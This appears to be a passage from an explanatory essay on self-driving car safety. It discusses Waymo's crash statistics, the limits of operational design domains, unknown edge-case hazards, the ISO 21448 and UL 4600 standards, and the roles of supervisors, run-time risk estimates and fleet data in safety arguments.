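The ban was still in force in late November 2026.

### How a low crash rate and a repeated failure can both be true

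In November 2025 Waymo claimed 91 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. The following spring, on data from 170 million driverless miles, it was 13 times safer in crashes involving pedestrians, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. Thirteen times safer means about 92 per cent fewer crashes, so the two pedestrian figures are consistent.

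These figures come from Waymo, but there is some independent support for the trend. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although the number of crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles had tripled in 2025 as the company put more of them on the road. The analysis shows improvement over time, but not whether Waymo is 13 times safer than a human driver.

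A fair comparison between Waymo and human drivers has to match the types of road and the areas. Freeways generally have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so comparing Waymo's city miles with a human average that includes freeway driving would make Waymo look worse than it is. Comparing its freeway miles with a city average would have the opposite effect. The November 2025 claims are probably weak evidence about freeways, because Waymo had only just begun offering freeway rides to the public.

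The press reports of these figures give no confidence intervals. The width of an interval depends mainly on the number of crashes, which can be small even over many miles. If human drivers would have had 65 pedestrian crashes on the same roads and Waymo had 5, Waymo would appear 13 times safer, but with 95 per cent confidence the true figure could be from about 6 to 40. With ten times as many crashes for both, the range would narrow to about 10 to 18.

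Fatal accidents are so rare that even 170 million miles of driving is too little to establish their rate. At the limit that Junietz and colleagues derived for people using German motorways, that distance would produce an average of only 0.6 fatal accidents. A system with a rate several times that limit could easily drive as far without one.

In 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles after minor collisions with obstacles in the road. In January 2026 one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are investigating. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the board, told CBS News that self-driving vehicles should meet a higher standard and that companies must implement them properly before they become widespread.

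Most of the failures that led to the restrictions do not appear in crash statistics. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or from the 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. A car that drives through roadworks at speed without hitting anyone still adds crash-free miles to the safety record.

These failures are also rare compared with the distance the fleet covers. In 2025 NHTSA estimated that Waymo's fleet drove about two million miles a week. At that rate, the eight entries between 1 October and 6 November 2026 would amount to roughly one per 1.3 million miles, and the fleet has grown since that estimate.

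Even if such failures began to cause crashes, the average might hardly change. Suppose human drivers cause one unit of harm per million miles on every kind of road, and an ADS causes 0.09, or 91 per cent less. Now suppose that one mile in every 1,000 passes active roadworks, and that the ADS causes 20 units of harm per million miles there. Its overall rate is

0.999 × 0.09 + 0.001 × 20 ≈ 0.11

The ADS would still cause 89 per cent less harm than human drivers overall. But it would be 20 times as dangerous as a human driver to people repairing the road, and its good record elsewhere would not make them any safer while they worked.

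## Judging when written limits are not enough

A map can keep a car off freeways, but not out of a lane that a contractor closed ten minutes ago. An assessor can often work out before launch which hazards a written limit will control by asking five questions about each one:

1. Can engineers name it in advance?
2. Can the vehicle detect it before meeting it?
3. Is there a safe way out in the time that remains?
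4. Does excluding it leave a service that people can use?
5. Does it arise independently of how the vehicle and other road users behave?

No standard contains this test. It combines difficulties that researchers have mostly studied separately. If every answer is yes, the safety argument for that hazard can rely mostly on a limit. If any answer is no, the developer needs something besides the limit, such as evidence that the vehicle can handle the hazard.

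### Five hazards

| Hazard | Can engineers name it? | Can the car detect it beforehand? | Is there a safe way out? | Is the service usable without it? | Is it independent of behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | Yes, in mm/h | Usually, from forecasts and sensors | Usually, if the car acts before the limit | Yes, in a dry climate | Yes |
| Flooded road | Yes | Partly, because depth is hard to judge | Yes, if the car stops short of the water | Usually, if only flood-prone roads close | Yes |
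| Unmapped roadworks | Yes | Often late | Sometimes, by stopping or merging | No, they can appear on any road | Mostly |
| Police traffic break | Yes, if they know the practice | It may detect the patrol cars but miss their meaning | Yes, by staying behind | No, police can start one on any freeway | No |
| Sudden cut-in | Yes | Rarely | Only if the car has left room | No, it can happen wherever there is traffic | No |

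Heavy rain is the condition best handled by a limit. In the hypothetical motorway example, the limit rules out 30 of 450 trips a year, or about 7 per cent, which a commuter might accept. In a city where it rained too hard on one trip in three, the answer to the fourth question would probably change to no, and the developer would have to make the car able to drive in heavier rain. An assessor therefore has to ask the questions again whenever a service moves to a new place.

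A flooded road is less clear-cut. At 40 mph, a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s² stops in about 49 metres, so it can avoid the water if it recognises it 60 metres ahead. But Waymo's car in San Antonio drove into water it had detected, and no limit can correct that mistake.

For roadworks, the answer to the fourth question is decisive. Contractors might put out cones on any road, so a developer could not exclude every such road and still have somewhere to drive. It can exclude freeways, where speeds are higher, but its cars must still recognise cones in town.

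A police traffic break is difficult mainly because an engineer may never have heard of one. Once developers know about it, they don't need to exclude it, because the safe response is to slow down and stay behind. In 2019, Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Frank Fratrik published a checklist that suits such cases, because developers use it to state which rare elements, such as toll booths and police traffic stops, are in scope. Koopman's blog, which also carries *Operational Design Domain Metrics (Metrics Episode 11)* (2020), reprints the checklist. A developer who lists a rare element as in scope commits to testing the car's response to it, even though the car may meet it only once a year.

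A sudden cut-in fails most of the questions. The other driver decides when it happens, and the danger depends partly on the gap the automated car left. Precautionary safety, which sets speeds and margins in advance, suits this hazard much better than an ODD.

The answers on detection and escape need to be quantified, and an average can be misleading. Suppose a car needs 110 metres to stop and recognises cones at 150 metres on average. If it recognises one set in 20 at only 90 metres, it will run into those roadworks despite its average margin of 40 metres.

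### Why no list is complete

An assessor can ask these questions only about hazards that somebody has identified. Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that there will always be more to find, because the world contains a practically infinite number of rare situations. Together, these situations are common enough to matter. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed.

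Suppose 10,000 kinds of hazard are missing from a specification, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million hours. It would then meet one of them about every 1,000 hours. In a million hours of test driving, the developer would find about 950 of the kinds. Even if it fixed all of those, the car would still meet one of the other 9,050 about every 1,105 hours, so the testing would have reduced the rate of these encounters by less than a tenth. If only ten kinds were missing, each met once every 10,000 hours, the overall rate before testing would be the same, but the developer would almost certainly find them all.

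The developer's log of surprises can help an assessor tell these situations apart. With the 10,000 rare kinds, the log would hold about 1,000 encounters, and about 905 of them would be the only one of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, takes that share, about 90 per cent, as the probability that the next surprise will be of a new kind. With the ten common kinds, the estimate would be close to zero. The estimate depends on how finely the developer sorts encounters into kinds, so the assessor should check the sorting too.

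Some edge cases contain only ordinary things. Koopman's example is a person touching a pole with a stop sign on it. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". A specification could list people, poles and stop signs and still not mention this difference. No team will write a line for every combination, since 100 ordinary items form 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three.

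A new hazard may reveal a condition that the specification omits or a failure to handle one that it includes. If a car skids on a town's cobbled streets, the specification is incomplete if the ODD omits road surfaces, but the design has failed if the ODD includes cobbles. ISO 21448 makes a similar distinction between an insufficiency of specification and a performance insufficiency, which is a limit to what the system can technically do.

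An omitted condition and a failure inside the limits call for different remedies. If the written limits omit a condition, the developer has to decide whether to exclude it or collect evidence on it. If the system fails inside its limits, the developer also has to ask why its existing evidence did not reveal the fault. Waymo's school-bus recall was the second kind, since the company had designed its cars to give way to school buses.

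It can be hard to tell whether a failure comes from the driving system or from a gap in the written ODD. Koopman notes in a blog post that poor figures for perception or planning may come from an ODD that is narrower than intended. A car may fail to predict the movements of 20 soldiers running in formation because nobody thought to include them. A developer also has a motive to blame every failure on an omission from the ODD, because the failure then doesn't count against the system's record inside it. An assessor should judge each incident by the ODD as it stood the day before.

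### Unknown hazards in ISO 21448 and UL 4600

ISO 21448 sorts the scenarios within an ODD by whether the developer knows of them and whether they could lead to hazardous behaviour (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025, *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*). The developer tries to reduce the risk from hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. If a test driver comes across a traffic break that no engineer had considered, that scenario becomes known, but the car is no safer until the developer changes the software or the limits.

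Developers cannot count the unknown scenarios, so they have to argue that few remain. Koopman and Widen (2024) write in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that the standard allows for improvement in stages but presumes that no unreasonable risk is left at the first release. They doubt that this is achievable if hazards are heavy-tailed. In the example with 10,000 missing kinds of hazard, a developer could follow the process diligently for a million hours and still launch with nine-tenths of the unknown hazards in place.

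UL 4600, a safety standard written for autonomous vehicles, makes more allowance for this. As Koopman and Widen describe it, the standard allows for a developer expecting the risk to be acceptable at launch while still being quite unsure of it. The developer must therefore track safety performance indicators in service and use what it learns to update the design. One indicator might be the number of times the car left its ODD without detecting it. The standard also gives long lists of prompts to remind the developer of unusual conditions that the ODD might have missed.

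UL 4600 also strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards. Carmakers usually judge each hazard separately, which can greatly understate the total risk. If a system has 1,000 hazards and each causes one fatal accident in 10 billion hours, each looks negligible, but together they cause one fatal accident in 10 million hours. That is ten times the target rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour used earlier. The total still omits any hazard that nobody has listed, so the indicators are still necessary.

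### Koopman's objection, and a reply

Koopman and Widen object mainly to the phrase "in a given environment" in the usual definition of a safety case. The phrase caused little trouble while humans operated the machines, because a pilot, for instance, was supposed to avoid extreme weather. A driverless car has no such person aboard, so somebody or something else has to refuse trips outside the ODD and respond safely when an unforeseen event suddenly forces the car out of it. A safety case that covers only the given environment can omit both tasks. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) asks who or what handles a departure from the specified environment.

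They consider detecting that departure harder than responding to it. A machine-learned component may have no feature that indicates the change. If its training images contain few people in yellow clothing, it may fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person. The vehicle is then outside the conditions its developers prepared it for and has no signal indicating this.

They also argue that a car can stay within its limits, avoid every collision and still do harm. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 robotaxi incidents, many of which obstructed its crews. Nobody showed conclusively that any of these incidents injured anyone, but a car that blocks a fire engine can delay a rescue several streets away.

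Koopman and Widen therefore propose a definition of the safety case that does not refer to a given environment. The developer would instead show that the system meets a comprehensive set of safety constraints. One constraint might require a car to clear the traffic lanes whenever a fire engine is nearby with its siren on, even if the software calculates that a collision is unlikely. The limits that most ODDs contain, such as road type and rain rate, cannot express this requirement.

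They are right that a safety case must cover enforcement, but their objection is a weaker argument against having written limits at all. An incomplete ODD still narrows what the developer has to prove. If a car takes 20 seconds to detect snowfall and stop, excluding snow means the developer has to show that the car can handle snow for those 20 seconds rather than for perhaps an hour of driving. Koopman himself wrote in the 2020 post that an incomplete ODD might be acceptable if the vehicle could always detect when something had forced it outside the ODD.

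This reply works only for exits that the car detects, and it does not help with a mattress on the road. The proposed definition also has a gap, because somebody has to list the constraints and the people they protect, and that list may be incomplete. Koopman and Widen call their definitions the start of a discussion.

### Where the ODD enters a safety argument

The 2025 safety argument by Gyllenhammar and colleagues already includes enforcement in its claim. They present it in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that breaks a claim into smaller goals until each can be supported with evidence. The top goal is that the ADS is acceptably safe to operate, and three of the goals beneath it directly concern the ODD.

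Goal 3 is that the quantitative risk norm, the budget for harm, covers every type of loss event (accident or near-accident) that could occur within the ODD. Like the norm's incident types, the list of loss event types can be exhaustive even if nobody has foreseen every cause. Gyllenhammar and colleagues add a category for all "other" events, but if the category is empty, the developer has no data on how often such events will happen. The goal also assumes that the developer has specified and understood the ODD well enough.

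The next place where the ODD matters is goal 8, that the car's models are valid within it. They include the exposure model, which estimates how often events such as animals running into the road occur, and the interaction model, which predicts how other road users will respond. The goal has three parts:

- The models correspond to the current ODD (goal 18).
- Data from the fleet continually confirm or reject them (goal 19).
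- The developer checks them again whenever the ODD changes (goal 20).

If the developer extended the motorway feature to night driving, goal 20 would require new evidence on animals, because a model built from daytime recordings might badly underestimate how often the car meets them. A change in the world, such as a sudden rise in lorry traffic, is harder to catch, because the written ODD stays the same and only data from the fleet can show that the exposure model is wrong. Gyllenhammar and colleagues do not consider real-time checks on the models necessary for their argument, so a car could rely on outdated figures for some time.

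Goal 9 is that the vehicle stays within the ODD while it operates. Some risk of undetected exits will always remain, so this goal needs a measured rate of such exits rather than a promise that none will happen.

In Gyllenhammar and colleagues' table of open research gaps, only goal 19 belongs to these parts of the argument. They ask what continuous data collection would mean for safety. The other open goals concern the rest of the system:

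| Open goals | What researchers still have to work out |
|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | How to build precautionary limits into the car's picture of its situation, and make that picture quick enough to compute while driving |
| 10, 11 and 13 | How to estimate reliably what the perception, the vehicle and its sensors can currently do |
| 12 | How to implement the whole picture dependably |
| 14 | How to deploy anomaly detection |
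| 15, 16 and 17 | How to extend precautionary safety to every type of loss event and to a full ADS |

Goals 3 and 9 are missing from the table, but an assessor should not treat them as solved. Goal 3 depends on specifying the ODD well, which Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren rated as a fundamental challenge in their review published the same year. The argument is also a fragment that leaves the concrete solutions at the bottom of the diagram to future work, so a developer who adopted it would have a structure for its evidence but would still have to produce it.

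### What supervisors, risk estimates and field data add

A supervisor is a separate part of the system that watches the rest and intervenes if necessary. In a doer-checker design, one component proposes a path and another accepts or rejects it. In the earlier case of a car with weak brakes approaching a blind bend, the ODD permits 100 km/h, but a checker could calculate that the car could not stop within the distance it can see, and reject the plan. A supervisor can therefore catch a bad decision made within the ODD's limits, which a monitor that checks only those limits cannot do.

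Gyllenhammar and colleagues regard supervision as the only solution that lets a system adapt properly when parts of it degrade. But the number of possible degradations makes a supervisor hard to build, and their table of gaps lists scaling it up to a complex ADS as an obstacle.

A checker may also miss the same hazards as the planner. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous path once every 1,000 hours, and an independent checker misses one in 1,000 of these paths. One dangerous path then gets through every million hours. But if 5 per cent of the dangerous paths arise because a camera system they share failed to recognise something, and the checker misses all of these, one gets through roughly every 20,000 hours. The developer can reduce this risk by giving the checker its own sensors, at extra cost.

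Run-time risk assessment estimates the current danger instead of classifying conditions as inside or outside the ODD. A common measure is the brake-threat number, which is the braking the car needs to avoid a collision divided by the braking it has available. Suppose another car cuts in 15 metres ahead at 60 km/h while the automated car is doing 100. After half a second's delay, 9.4 metres remain, and the automated car must slow at about 6.5 m/s² to match the other car's speed in time. With healthy brakes that can deliver 8 m/s², the number is 0.8 and the car can avoid a crash. With a fault that limits braking to 4 m/s², the number is 1.6 and braking alone is not enough, yet an ODD would treat both situations alike.

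The estimate depends on predicting what the other driver will do. If the other car cuts in at 100 km/h, the gap does not shrink and the estimate is zero, although a sudden stop by that driver could still cause a crash. Models that consider more possibilities need more data, and the number of possible situations multiplies as the developer adds factors. Gyllenhammar and colleagues also question how a developer could show before launch that such estimates are reliable. They found nothing in the literature on how dynamic risk assessment, which predicts risk while the car drives, should account for the later effects of a tactical decision, such as being boxed in ten seconds after an overtaking manoeuvre that looked safe.

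Operational data can reveal hazards that nobody had identified, which supervisors and risk estimates can't reliably do. The data also show how often known hazards occur and whether people respond to the vehicle as its developers expected. Gyllenhammar and colleagues see the data's main use as containing the risk that remains after launch. It is hard to find leading indicators, which give warning before anyone gets hurt, and to connect them convincingly to safety. Hard braking, for instance, is easy to count, but a car that never brakes hard may be driving carefully or may have failed to detect a pedestrian.

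A small fleet can take decades to encounter a rare hazard. If 100 cars each drive ten hours a day, they cover 365,000 hours a year and will meet a hazard that occurs once in 10 million hours about once every 27 years. A fleet of 10,000 will meet it between three and four times a year. Koopman, in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, expects each tenfold growth in a fleet to turn a new batch of quirks into real problems. A clean record with 100 cars is weak support for a plan to run 10,000, so an assessor can reasonably ask the developer to grow in steps, with conditions for each step set in advance.

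A developer may find a hazard in the data but be unable to fix it. Koopman warns that retraining may fail to change a machine-learned system's behaviour, and suspects that the problem is worse where a single network handles everything from sensor input to driving. *Weekly News*, a newsletter he co-writes, says that three of Waymo's recalls each followed a failed quick fix. Before a developer lifts a restriction, it should have to show that the new software handles the recorded failures and variations on them, such as the same lane closure at night, in rain or with half the cones knocked over.
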